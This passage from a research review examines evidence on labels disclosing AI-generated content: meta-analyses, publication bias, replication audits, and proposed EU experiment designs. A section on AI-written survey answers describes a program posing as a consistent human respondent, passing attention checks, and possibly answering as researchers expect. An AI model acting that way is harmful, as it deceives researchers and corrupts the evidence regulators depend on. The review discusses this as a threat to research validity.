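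The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues covers studies in areas such as management, finance and healthcare, so its average measures aversion to AI in general. It contains many comparisons of "AI labels", but it uses that phrase for the kind of AI a study described, such as an algorithm, an assistant or a robot, rather than for disclosure notices. It is useful here mainly because disclosure can have an effect only if people react differently to AI than to a human.

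The true effects vary widely, with a τ of about 0.5 and a prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78. If they are normally distributed, zero lies 0.42 standard deviations above the average of −0.21, so people would respond more favourably to AI than to a human in roughly a third of settings. The advantage for AI would be larger than 0.2 in about a fifth of settings.

IPIE's *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023) cites a review of psychology that helps put this spread in context. The average τ was 0.09 for close replications and between 0.31 and 0.35 for syntheses of more varied experiments. If the average effect were −0.21 and τ were 0.09, only about 1% of settings would have a positive effect.

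"Setting" is a loose term here, because more than half of the variance is between effects reported in the same article, where one team may have tested several products or outcomes. The average effect in a new article would vary less, with a prediction interval from about −0.87 to 0.45, and would be positive about a quarter of the time.

Zehnle and colleagues also report an I² of 96%, which means that about 96% of the variation in the results comes from real differences rather than chance. I² also depends on how precise the studies are, so it doesn't directly measure how much effects differ, though people often use it that way. The same τ of 0.5 would give an I² of 96% if the typical standard error were 0.1, but only 50% if it were 0.5.

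### What might explain the differences

Researchers can look for causes of heterogeneity with meta-regression, which relates each effect size to characteristics of its study. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Farahati, 2024) describes meta-regression as an extension of ordinary meta-analysis.

In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.27 when people compared AI with a human expert, but 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. Emotional responses were more negative (−0.31) than judgements of qualities such as competence (−0.11). The effect was −0.38 in within-subject studies and −0.19 in the others, a gap similar to the one between Longoni and colleagues' two headline experiments. This supports the suspicion that people react more strongly to AI when they can compare it directly with a human.

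Meta-regression compares studies whose characteristics weren't randomly assigned. For example, studies that used experts as the comparison may also have covered riskier decisions. Zehnle and colleagues examined about twenty characteristics, mostly one at a time, so chance could explain some of the weaker patterns, including the one for within-subject designs (p = 0.04).

Only 21 of the 440 effects (4.8%) came from field settings. Their average was −0.25, with a confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.05, so they show little about whether laboratory results hold up in ordinary life. According to the paper's abstract, effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the individual study characteristics only weakly support this. The effect was smaller for observed behaviour (−0.14) than for other outcomes (−0.23), and smaller with real incentives (−0.16) than without (−0.22), but neither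 difference was statistically significant. Field effects were slightly larger than the rest.

The dataset also provides little evidence about differences between regions, because region is missing for 42% of the effects and about two thirds of the remainder are from the Americas. European effects averaged −0.16, and neither American nor Asian effects differed significantly from them. The results file's table of averages by region appears to contain an error, since it repeats the figures for online and offline samples.

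### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Reactions to AI have become less negative over time:

| Year of publication | Number of effects | All responses | Judgements | Emotions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

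The change from −0.42 to −0.12 is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Experience with ChatGPT is also unlikely to explain it, because the newest articles in the dataset date from 2023 and their authors would have collected most of their data before many people used generative AI.

People may have become more comfortable with AI through earlier products, such as recommendation systems and voice assistants. Researchers also changed what they studied. If later teams tested AI on tasks it does well, the average effect would have shrunk even if nobody's attitude had changed. Larger samples and preregistration could also have shrunk the average, because they reduce exaggerated effect sizes. Repeating a 2016 experiment with its original materials would help separate these explanations.

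Although the average effect on judgements reached zero in the articles published from 2020, the large label experiments run between 2023 and 2025 mostly found that labels on content still lowered belief, by about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. People may accept that AI is good at scheduling or forecasting but still doubt a news photograph it made. None of the syntheses described here establishes whether the effect of an "AI-generated" label on belief is shrinking.

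### Testing for missing studies

The average effect in a meta-analysis is misleading if journals publish significant results and reject the rest. Researchers look for this publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with precise studies close together and small studies spread out on both sides. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel will be partly empty. Egger's test checks whether effects grow as standard errors grow.

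Other methods try to correct the average. One, PET, fits a line relating effect size to standard error and extends it to a standard error of zero, to estimate the effect in an infinitely large study. If the true effect were 0.2 and journals published only significant results, published studies with 50 people per group would show an average effect of about 0.50, and those with 393 per group about 0.22.

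| Method applied to one average study of each size | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Weighted average with no correction | 0.25 |
| PET, a straight line through the standard errors | 0.07 |
| PEESE, which uses squared standard errors | 0.18 |
| True effect | 0.20 |

PEESE does best in this example, but PET does better when the true effect is zero, and researchers don't know the true effect in advance. Selection models instead estimate how much less likely non-significant results are to be published. Replication Index's *Review of "Correcting for Bias in Psychology"* (2025) describes a simulation in which Carter and colleagues compared seven methods across 432 scenarios. No method performed well in all of them.

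A funnel plot can also be uneven for reasons other than bias. People in a small laboratory study may look at a label more carefully than people in a large online survey, in which case the small study's larger effect would be real.

Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.21 is not corrected for publication bias. They left the output of their publication-bias tests out of their results file to keep it short, and the abstract gives no corrected figure. Other researchers can run the tests from the code. Until someone reports the results, it is safest to treat −0.21 as the average of the reported results, which may be further from zero than the true average.

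Research on environmental labels suggests that correcting for publication bias could matter. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices*, a preregistered synthesis of 49 studies with 150,221 participants, found an average effect on behaviour of d = 0.25 before correction. The effect was 0.31 online and 0.07 offline. According to Green Queen's *Eco-Labels Aren't As Effective As We Think*, the average fell when the researchers adjusted for publication bias.

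### Two views of AI-written news

Kim, Lee and Park, writing in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, pooled 41 effects from 31 studies in which news carried either an AI label or a human one. The AI label reduced the credibility of both the source and the message by a small but statistically significant amount. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, an earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments by Wang and Huang, found a small negative effect of AI authorship on credibility, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news. The two teams probably pooled many of the same experiments, so their agreement on credibility shouldn't count as two independent findings.

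Kim and colleagues tested three possible reasons why the penalty varied. Only one was statistically significant, with the AI label lowering ratings more when a human had actually written the text. But in Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, the label lowered ratings of human and AI headlines by similar amounts. Their comparison is stronger evidence because the headlines covered the same stories.

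Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. Their review appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 47 studies and found no consistent AI penalty. Their abstract adds that most results showed no difference between news attributed to AI and to humans. They classified the direction of each study's results where they could:

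| Comparison and outcome | Negative | No effect | Mixed | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human authorship, credibility | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 28 |
| AI or human authorship, trust | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Disclosure, credibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Disclosure, trust | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The abstract overstates the case for no difference, since only 14 of the 43 authorship results found none and just as many were mixed. The discussion section is more careful and includes a warning against treating the counts as evidence of a general null effect.

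The evidence on disclosure is thin. Only ten of the 47 studies dealt with it, and only one of those tested disclosure separately from authorship. Three of the ten did not experimentally vary disclosure. The one positive result came from an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues on fact-checking help from an AI, not on notices that AI had generated the news. The paper's title includes the claim that such help "can decrease headline discernment".

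Licenji and Hoxha's review also seems to be missing some of the best experiments. Its largest reported sample is about 2,159 people, smaller than the main samples of Longoni and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi, and Wang and colleagues. The reviewers couldn't obtain the full text of 29 of the 110 papers they sought, and one person did all the screening and coding. Only nine of the 47 studies in the review reported preregistration.

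### How counts and averages can disagree

Counting studies by whether they found an effect ignores the effect's size and the study's precision. The median sample in Licenji and Hoxha's review was about 336 people. If 28 experiments of that size each compared two equal groups, and the true effect was always −0.15, each would have only about a 28% chance of a significant result. Around eight would find a penalty and 20 would find "no effect".

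A reader who counts these results would conclude that AI authorship usually makes no difference. Pooling them would give an average close to −0.15 with a standard error of about 0.02, which is strong evidence of a small penalty. Counting would still mislead with more studies of the same size, because about 200 of 280 experiments would fail to detect the penalty.

Low power can explain the null results in the review but not the six positive ones, because significant positive results would almost never occur if the true effect were −0.15 everywhere. Some of the positive results probably reflect real differences between settings. Others may reflect differences in the writing, because some studies in the review used different texts for AI and human authors. Altay and Gilardi's participants preferred ChatGPT's headlines when they were unlabelled, so a study that compares different texts can find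 a preference for AI even if the label itself has a negative effect.

The "mixed" category also loses information. A study that finds a drop for political news and none for sport counts as mixed, whereas a meta-analysis would average the two effects. The average, however, would obscure a difference that might matter to an editor.

Licenji and Hoxha did not pool the results because the studies used different labels and outcomes, and many did not report comparable effect sizes. A small average penalty with wide variation between studies fits both syntheses better than "AI labels reduce credibility" or "AI labels make no difference".

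### The IPIE's change of emphasis

The IPIE has published two meta-analyses that seem to give regulators opposite advice about labels. Its summary for policymakers, *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023), named content labelling and corrective information as the two solutions with "growing scientific consensus" behind them. In 2026, the IPIE concluded that labels "should not be treated as reliable standalone interventions", according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026).

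The 2023 conclusion about labels came from 18 studies in ten publications. Most of the labels marked a claim as disputed by fact-checkers, a post as false, or a source as poorly rated. None disclosed that AI had made the content. The literature search ended in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The average effect was g = 0.72 (g is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples), which is several times larger than the effects of AI labels on belief in the large preregistered experiments.

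Even for fact-check labels, 0.72 is probably too high. Individual effects ranged from 0.09 to 2.88, and the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 1.05. If the studies had roughly equal weights, that interval implies a τ of about 0.7, so labels would have no benefit or do harm in about one setting in seven. IPIE also acknowledged some of its funnel plots were asymmetrical, which suggests small studies may have raised the averages. The effect was 0.35 for political misinformation and 0.22 for text labels with a warning sign, and it varied much less within those groups.

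The summary for policymakers left out most of this. It also included the claim that the findings "do not vary by geography", although only two publications in the meta-analysis had samples known to be from outside the United States, which is far too few to support that claim.

The 2026 meta-analysis covered misinformation produced by generative AI. It drew on 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, but some of those effects concern how believable AI-made falsehoods are, not labels. Labels saying that content was AI-generated or potentially misleading reduced credibility modestly on average, though their effects varied widely by design and context. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that a badly designed label can have no effect or backfire.

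The two conclusions are therefore less contradictory than they seem. People who see a notice that AI made a post still have to work out whether to believe it, which they don't have to do when the notice is that the post is false. Notices that a post is false should therefore have a larger effect on belief in false posts, and they did in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. A regulator who cited the 2023 report to support AI labels would be relying on evidence about a different intervention.

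The 2026 report favours giving people information before they see misleading content, such as a short explanation of how AI systems generate text and make mistakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka put the effect at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The report also describes growing scepticism of AI-made images, and newer studies in which people rate AI-written text as more accurate and credible. Labels may therefore become less informative on images than on text, because viewers may already suspect that an image is AI-made.

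Both IPIE reports focus on misinformation, so they treat a drop in belief as an improvement. A meta-analysis of discernment would also need to include accurate labelled content, and so far only a few large experiments have tested both accurate content and misinformation.

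## Research practice and replication records

Pooling experiments doesn't correct the mistakes in them, so the reliability of this research also depends on whether researchers commit to a plan, have a reason for their sample size and let other people check their data. Nobody appears to have audited AI disclosure experiments on these points, but several teams have audited neighbouring fields that study how people use computers, robots and other machines. Some disclosure experiments come from those fields.

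### Audits of neighbouring fields

The most detailed audit covers the human-computer interaction conference CHI. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, took random samples of 118 papers from 2017 and 127 from 2022 and checked them against 45 criteria. These are the criteria that matter most for judging an experiment:

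| Practice | CHI 2017 | CHI 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered a study | 0% | 6% |
| Justified the sample size (quantitative work) | 1% | 6% |
| Shared raw quantitative data | 1% | 12% |
| Shared analysis code | 1% | 10% |
| Reported effect sizes | 37% | 52% |
| Reported confidence intervals | 11% | 20% |

The rates are slightly generous because a paper passed if any one of its studies met the criterion. However, the preregistration rate is also harsh, because it includes interview studies and other exploratory work that few people would expect to be preregistered. Only 27 of the papers from 2022 set out to test hypotheses, which is the kind of work where preregistration matters most. If all seven preregistered papers were among them, about a quarter of the hypothesis-testing papers were preregistered.

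The 6% represents only seven papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11%. *Apéritif*, which describes a software tool for writing preregistrations, reports a rate of 1.11% across four years of CHI papers. Preregistration was rare at CHI by either figure, though probably becoming more common.

Sharing data and code helps only if other people can reproduce the published numbers from them. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the results of every CHI paper that had shared both. The researchers fully reproduced 49% of them. In the social and behavioural sciences, the Center for Open Science reports precise reproduction for 77% of papers that shared data and code. The two projects may have defined success differently, but 49% is a poor result for papers whose authors chose to share their data and code.

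*Human Factors*, a journal about how people work with machines and other systems, has similar problems. Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025) checked five years of its articles for sample-size justifications, preregistration, and shared data, code and materials in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*. Most articles didn't mention such practices. The abstract gives no percentages to compare with CHI's.

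A companion audit, *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, 2025), found that 8.59% of the journal's studies aimed to replicate an earlier result. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) cites a lower rate, 3%, for human-computer interaction in 2014. But the audit's breakdown implies only 41 replications, and about three quarters of them shared an author with the original study, which leaves about ten independent replications in five years.

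Research on people and robots has the smallest samples. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) reviewed nine recent meta-analyses of such studies. The four that reported a median sample size put it between 21 and 37 people. Studies that small would usually miss an effect the size that labels typically have on belief. Studies also often left out basic statistics, so the meta-analysts had to exclude some studies. Some researchers measured attitudes with scales they had written themselves and never validated.

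In *Open Science Practices by Early Career HCI Researchers* (2024), 18 researchers described barriers to open science, including a lack of incentives, training and time, resistance from colleagues, and worries about privacy and intellectual property. Some of these worries are legitimate. For example, interview transcripts can identify people, though a spreadsheet of accuracy ratings rarely will.

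### One practitioner's experience

Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, writes in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025) that he has read hundreds of experimental papers on how people work with AI and algorithms, and that fewer than 10% had open data. He emailed many authors to ask for data and materials. About 20% sent them within a day, and these were typically researchers in economics, management and business schools. Most of the others never answered, and he heard nothing from computer scientists.

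This is one person's experience, and he chose papers that were useful to him, so they aren't a random sample. His figure for open data is still close to that of the CHI audit, where 12% of quantitative papers shared raw data in 2022. He also blames the conferences, and quotes CHI's instructions to authors, which "strongly" encourage supplementary materials under a heading that calls them optional.

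Two of his other claims have less support. He sees no improvement, but Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found that 10 of their 17 transparency criteria had improved in five years. He also cites psychology as a field that has largely reformed its methods. Hardwicke's *Prevalence of transparent research practices in psychology* examined 400 randomly chosen articles from 2022 and found that transparency had risen only modestly since 2017 and that researchers still widely neglected it. The Center for Open Science could get the data for only 24% of 600 social and behavioural papers from 2009 to 2018. Human-computer interaction looks worse than neighbouring fields, but their standards aren't high either.

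Collins thinks few people will try to replicate experiments in human-AI research, so he doesn't expect a wave of failed replications. Many of the experiments use custom software or a purpose-built model, which costs too much to rebuild. *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) cites estimates that only 2 to 3.5% of CHI authors share their code as open source, and proposes recreating the software from the published description. If that works reliably, the cost could fall a lot.

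Cost is already a weak excuse for not replicating experiments on AI labels. Such an experiment needs a few headlines or an article, an image of the label and a short questionnaire. At the £1.20 per person that Ofcom paid for its trial, 4,000 participants would cost £4,800 plus the panel's fees.

### How label experiments compare

The seven large label experiments follow different norms from most of the papers in these audits. The researchers preregistered all seven and used samples many times larger than those in robot studies. Many of these researchers are political scientists, economists or business scholars, and people in those fields tended to answer Collins's emails.

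Those seven cannot be taken as typical, because they were grouped together partly for being preregistered. Licenji and Hoxha's review of AI-written news better reflects ordinary practice. About a fifth of its studies reported preregistration, well above CHI's 6%, but most of the results still have no public plan to check them against.

Sample sizes in this research are weakly justified. Li and Yang, Morosoli and colleagues, and Prajod and colleagues all gave a calculation, which is better than most CHI papers and the explainable-AI studies that Peters and Carman reviewed. But all three teams assumed a medium effect without deriving it from earlier results on labels. Leichtmann and colleagues treat this habit as a symptom of thin theory: if a theory doesn't predict how large an effect should be, researchers fall back on a convention. The habit is much harder to justify now that large experiments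 have measured label effects. A team that planned for the conventional effect of 0.5 standard deviations when the true effect was 0.2 would recruit about a sixth of the people it needed.

### How often published findings replicate

The closest benchmark for survey experiments on labels is *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which repeated 26 online experiments from an initial set of 41. All 41 were social science experiments published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018, and all had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

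To choose which experiments to repeat, the project ran a market in which 162 social scientists traded on whether each result would replicate. It then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. The replications used the same platform and exclusion rules as the original studies and averaged 1,018 participants each, compared with 292 in the originals. Each replication had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original.

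Fourteen of the 26 experiments (54%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. On average, the new effects were 45% as large as the original ones. The replication rate is uncertain because there were so few experiments (a 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 71%), and the selection rule favoured the extremes. The traders predicted the results well, as ten of the 12 experiments they trusted most replicated, compared with only four of the 12 they trusted least.

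*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the largest recent project, found nearly the same replication rate across a much wider range of research. It covers papers from 2009 to 2018, and the rate was 49.3% when each of its 164 papers counts once. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, so small samples don't explain the failures. In 9.7% of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

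The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For an experiment with two equal groups, this is equivalent to a fall from d = 0.52 to d = 0.20. The replication success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures of success. The highest rate came from pooling the original and replication data, which is a lenient test because the original data had already produced a positive result.

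The same programme, SCORE, also tested robustness by having at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers, making their own reasonable choices. Of these reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one. That margin is a quarter of a label effect of around 0.2, so the exact size of a published label effect deserves less confidence than its direction.

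None of these projects included AI disclosure experiments, and journals have tightened their rules since 2018. Their replication rates are still a reasonable starting point for judging a single positive result that nobody else has tested. Many of the smaller disclosure studies have samples like those of the 26 original experiments. Schilke and Reimann's dismissal-letter experiment, with 94 people, found a drop in trust of 0.46 standard deviations. If that effect shrank by the average amount, the true drop would be about 0.21, and a replication would need roughly 370 people per group rather than the original 47.

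The discount doesn't apply equally to every result in this field. Several teams, using samples of a thousand or more, have found that labels slightly lower belief, so that result has already passed something like the test that half of these findings failed. The starting rate of about 50% suits results that rest on one study better, such as Morosoli and colleagues' finding about political news or the reversal that Lin and Zhang reported for Weibo-style posts. Even for those, 50% is only a first guess, since the doubts about Lin and Zhang's result concern the posts and the procedure more than the possibility that it arose by chance.

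### Direct replications

Direct replications of research on reactions to AI are hard to find. The best-known example concerns algorithm aversion. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its predictions instead of their own. In their study 3b, before choosing whose predictions to use, one group saw the algorithm's predictions, one made their own, one did both, and one did neither. Seeing the algorithm err lowered the share who chose it by about 14 percentage points.

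Jung and Seiter repeated that study in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, according to *Replication report resources*, a page of teaching materials. The page calls theirs the only published replication of a paper that has inspired a great deal of later research. The result is encouraging and better than the average in the large projects. But the study is about losing confidence in a machine after watching it fail. Participants in every group knew that the predictions came from an algorithm, so the study doesn't test what happens when people learn that a machine was involved.

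No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of any of the large experiments on labels. Altay and Gilardi came close to repeating their own headline study, but their replication, like most in *Human Factors*, was not independent. Other teams have changed the content, the label, the question and the country all at once. Agreement among such studies is impressive because so much varied, but when they disagree, as on persuasion or implied authenticity, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

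### What preregistration leaves open

Suppose a team measures accuracy, credibility, trust, sharing and interest, and the label affects none of them. If the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, as Leichtmann and colleagues calculate. The team could then write its paper around that result as if it had predicted it. Registering a plan that names one main outcome and one analysis brings the chance back to 5%. Registration also lets readers see which studies a team planned but never published.

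Preregistration works only if the plan is specific. "We predict that AI labels reduce trust" leaves the team free to choose later among several trust questions, rules for excluding careless participants, and statistical models. A complete plan specifies all of these and the sample size. *Apéritif* identifies missing detail about study designs as one of the main problems with preregistrations at CHI, and mismatches between the plan and the published paper as another.

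Researchers can have good reason to change a registered plan. In one replication, Holzmeister and colleagues had planned to split participants into two income groups, then realised that the original study had used people's exact incomes. They followed the original and reported the change in the supplement to their paper. Readers can judge a change that is reported, but they can't judge an unreported one, like the missing hypothesis in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, unless somebody compares the registered plan with the paper.

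Preregistration also doesn't fix a weak treatment or a poor measure, as the statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Here are some ways of making your study replicable* (2023). He first recommends that researchers describe exactly what they did, use a stronger treatment, study the people most likely to respond, and take better measurements before and after treatment. He lists preregistration and large samples last. In his view, they only make it easier to see that a bad study isn't replicable.

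Adena and colleagues' newsletter experiment was large and preregistered, but so few people took in the picture credit that it could show very little about how people react to knowing that an image is AI-generated. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinion better because they asked people for their views both before and after the message, which removes much of the variation between people.

Some of Gelman's advice suits a scientist better than a regulator. A huge red label shown to people who dislike AI would produce a larger and more replicable effect. But the law calls for a modest icon that everyone will see, and a regulator needs to know that icon's effect. One of Gelman's readers, whose job involves testing programmes before a wider launch, similarly objected in the comments that results from the most responsive people won't hold when the programme reaches everybody else.

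*High replicability of newly discovered social behavioural findings*, a well-known paper by Protzko and colleagues, seemed to show that rigorous methods are enough to make findings replicable. It reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories that had used large samples, preregistration and open methods. The laboratories tried to replicate one another's results and succeeded in 86% of attempts. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as the original.

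*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The laboratories had preregistered the individual experiments but not the analysis behind the headline claim about replicability, which the article wrongly described as preregistered. In the retraction notice, the journal also raised concerns that the researchers had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. The researchers accepted that the preregistration statement was wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

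The 86% figure is therefore not a usable benchmark for preregistered label experiments. The retraction leaves the size of the benefit from rigorous methods unknown, but it is not evidence that those methods fail. The case also shows how easily a false claim of preregistration can pass review at a leading journal, even in a paper about rigour by specialists in the subject.

### AI-written survey answers

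Almost all of this research assumes that a person answered the questions, which has become less safe to assume on panels that pay people for each survey. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46% of the summaries involved a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that about a third of the Prolific participants they surveyed admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

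These figures are about writing tasks, where a chatbot saves effort. Most label experiments ask people to click on a scale, which is quicker than asking a chatbot, so the figures probably overstate the problem for accuracy ratings. Written explanations of what a label meant to someone are most at risk, and regulators need these to find out whether people understand a label.

A program that completes the whole survey is a bigger threat. Westwood (2025) built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It kept up a consistent invented identity and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such programs are taking surveys on real panels. But models have improved since the study, and passing an attention check is no longer much evidence that a participant is human.

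Random assignment doesn't solve the problem. It spreads AI respondents evenly across the groups, but the result is then an average over people and machines:

measured effect = (1 − q) × effect on people + q × effect on AI respondents

Survey answers generated by AI can make a label's measured effect too small or too large. Suppose a label lowers belief by 0.20 standard deviations among people, and 20% of respondents are programs that ignore it. The measured effect falls to 0.16, and the study needs about 56% more participants to have the same power. Programs may also work out what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. If the label lowers belief by 0.10 among people, but 10% of respondents are programs that show a drop of 0.80, the measured effect is 0.17. A larger sample from the same panel would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

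The large label experiments ran between 2023 and 2025, so programs like Westwood's are unlikely to have affected the early ones much. Wang and colleagues' probability sample has some extra protection because the operator recruits people by post, so nobody can sign up many fake members. A real member could still use an AI to answer the survey.

The problem will be worse for replications that start now. If a team repeats a 2023 experiment on an opt-in panel and finds half the original effect, the first result may have been inflated, people may have grown used to AI, or some of the new participants may not have been human. The ratings alone won't show which explanation is right.

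## Designs that would give regulators stronger evidence

Regulators mostly have to rely on one-off survey experiments in a single country or platform data in which nobody assigned labels at random. They would have stronger evidence if researchers ran one experiment in many countries, randomised labels on a live platform, compared places with and without a labelling duty, or repeated the same survey experiment as AI use spreads.

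### One experiment in ten countries

An experiment in ten EU countries would test whether the EU's icon works the same way in different languages. Teams in each country would show people the same mock social media feed, with or without the icon. The countries should differ in AI use, which is high in Denmark and low in Romania, and in how familiar people are with the letters "AI". Greece and Bulgaria would be useful because neither uses the Latin alphabet.

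Each participant would rate 24 posts, half of them true. Eight would be AI-made and carry the icon for a random half of participants. Another eight would be AI-made and never carry it, like unlabelled AI content in a real feed. The last eight would be human-made.

The teams would check that the questions work the same way in each language, then submit the plan as a registered report. FORRT recommends registering every team's study and analysis code, so that nobody can drop a country because its result was inconvenient. A small pilot can catch unclear instructions, but FORRT warns against using one to estimate the size of an effect.

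### The smallest effect that would change policy

Before calculating a sample size, the Commission would have to say how large an effect would make it act. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects human performance. It advises researchers to set this threshold before the analysis and to use conventional values only when they have a reason to.

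A reasonable threshold is 0.1 standard deviations. Near the middle of a belief scale, a shift of that size moves about four people in 100 from believing a post to doubting it. If the icon made people that much worse at telling true posts from false ones, the Commission should change it. If the true change is smaller than 0.1 in either direction, the Commission can justify the icon only by people's right to know. Another regulator might choose 0.05, but the experiment would then need four times as many participants.

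With two equal groups and 80% power, the number of people needed in each country is

people = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ 0.1²

Here *v* is the variance of whatever the researchers calculate for each person, relative to the variance of people's average rating of one kind of post. The values below assume a correlation of 0.5 between a person's average ratings of true and false posts:

| What the experiment must detect in one country | v | People |
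|---|---|---|
| Average label effect of 0.1 | 0.75 | 2,400 |
| Difference of 0.1 between the effects on true and false posts | 1 | 3,100 |
| The same difference, if each person rates only true or only false posts | 4 | 12,600 |

Having everyone rate both kinds of post therefore reduces the required sample by three quarters. If the correlation were zero instead of 0.5, the sample size in the second row would double to about 6,300.

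Using more posts would also make the estimates more precise. Suppose the label's effect varies between posts with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using eight true and eight false posts would then add a standard error of 0.05 to the estimated difference between the label's effects on true and false posts, more than the 0.032 that comes from testing 4,000 people. Drawing each person's posts from a pool of 100 true and 100 false ones would cut the added error to 0.014. Testing more countries with the same few posts wouldn't reduce it, because every country would share the error.

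A sample of about 4,000 people per country, or 40,000 in total, would allow for both sources of error. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, but they accept a looser one for preregistered experiments with more than 1,000 people per group. This experiment would have 2,000 per group.

Paying 40,000 participants the £1.20 each that Ofcom paid before bonuses would cost £48,000. Panel fees, translation and fact-checking would add to that, and probability samples would cost far more. The experiment's main weakness is that participants would see a mock feed once and would know they were in a study.

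### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test can show that a label is harmless, which a null result alone can't. Researchers choose a range of effects too small to matter, here −0.1 to 0.1, and run one test against each end. They conclude that the effect is negligible only if they can reject both effects of −0.1 or lower and effects of 0.1 or higher. This means the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall inside the range.

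With 4,000 people and the large pool of posts, the interval extends about 0.057 either side of the estimate. If discernment rose by 0.02, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.08, and the Commission could treat the change as negligible. If it rose by 0.06, the interval would reach 0.12, and the result would be inconclusive because the change would be neither significant nor negligible. With 100 people, the interval would extend about 0.33 either side, so the test could never show that a change was negligible.

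If the true difference is zero, a test with 4,000 people has nearly an 80% chance of passing. A regulator who only wants to rule out harm can test one end of the range, which takes about 2,500 people, plus any extra needed to allow for variation between posts. Either way, the registration has to state the range, or researchers could widen it until the result fits.

Testing ten countries separately would also give a 40% chance of a significant result in at least one country even if the icon changed discernment in none of them. The main test should therefore be the average across countries. But if effects differ much between countries, the average is a poor guide to the effect in the 17 member states left out. If the average were zero and true effects varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.09, as in typical close replications, the effect in an untested country could lie anywhere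 from about −0.19 to 0.19.

FORRT describes a related test for checking existing small studies. It tests whether the true effect is smaller than the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For Schilke and Reimann's dismissal letter study, which had 47 people per group, that benchmark is about 0.31. If the true effect is zero, a replication with 4.5 times as many people (423 in total) would have about a 95% chance of showing that the effect is below the benchmark. That result would make the original study poor evidence, even if a small effect exists.

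### Outcomes to fix in advance

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Show several icons, some of them invented, and ask which ones appeared in the feed |
| Understanding | Ask whether AI made the whole post or changed part of it, and whether the icon means the post is false |
| Discernment | Compare the gap in belief between true and false posts with and without the icon |
| Belief in unlabelled content | Compare ratings of the unlabelled posts between groups, separately for true and false posts and for AI and human ones |
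| Behaviour | Let people open a post's source or spend part of their payment to send a correction |

Researchers must ask whether people noticed and understood the icons after collecting the ratings, because people who have just answered questions about icons will look for them. Answers about the invented icons show how many people are guessing.

Kelly and colleagues recommend naming one main outcome. The EU's Code presents its label as information about how content was made, so understanding is the natural main outcome, with discernment also measured as a safeguard. If 2,000 people in each country see the icon, the share who understand it would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The effect on unlabelled content is harder to detect. If it is as small as Pawelczyk and colleagues found, a sample of 4,000 in one country would have only about a 44% chance of detecting it,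 but the combined sample of 40,000 would almost certainly detect it.

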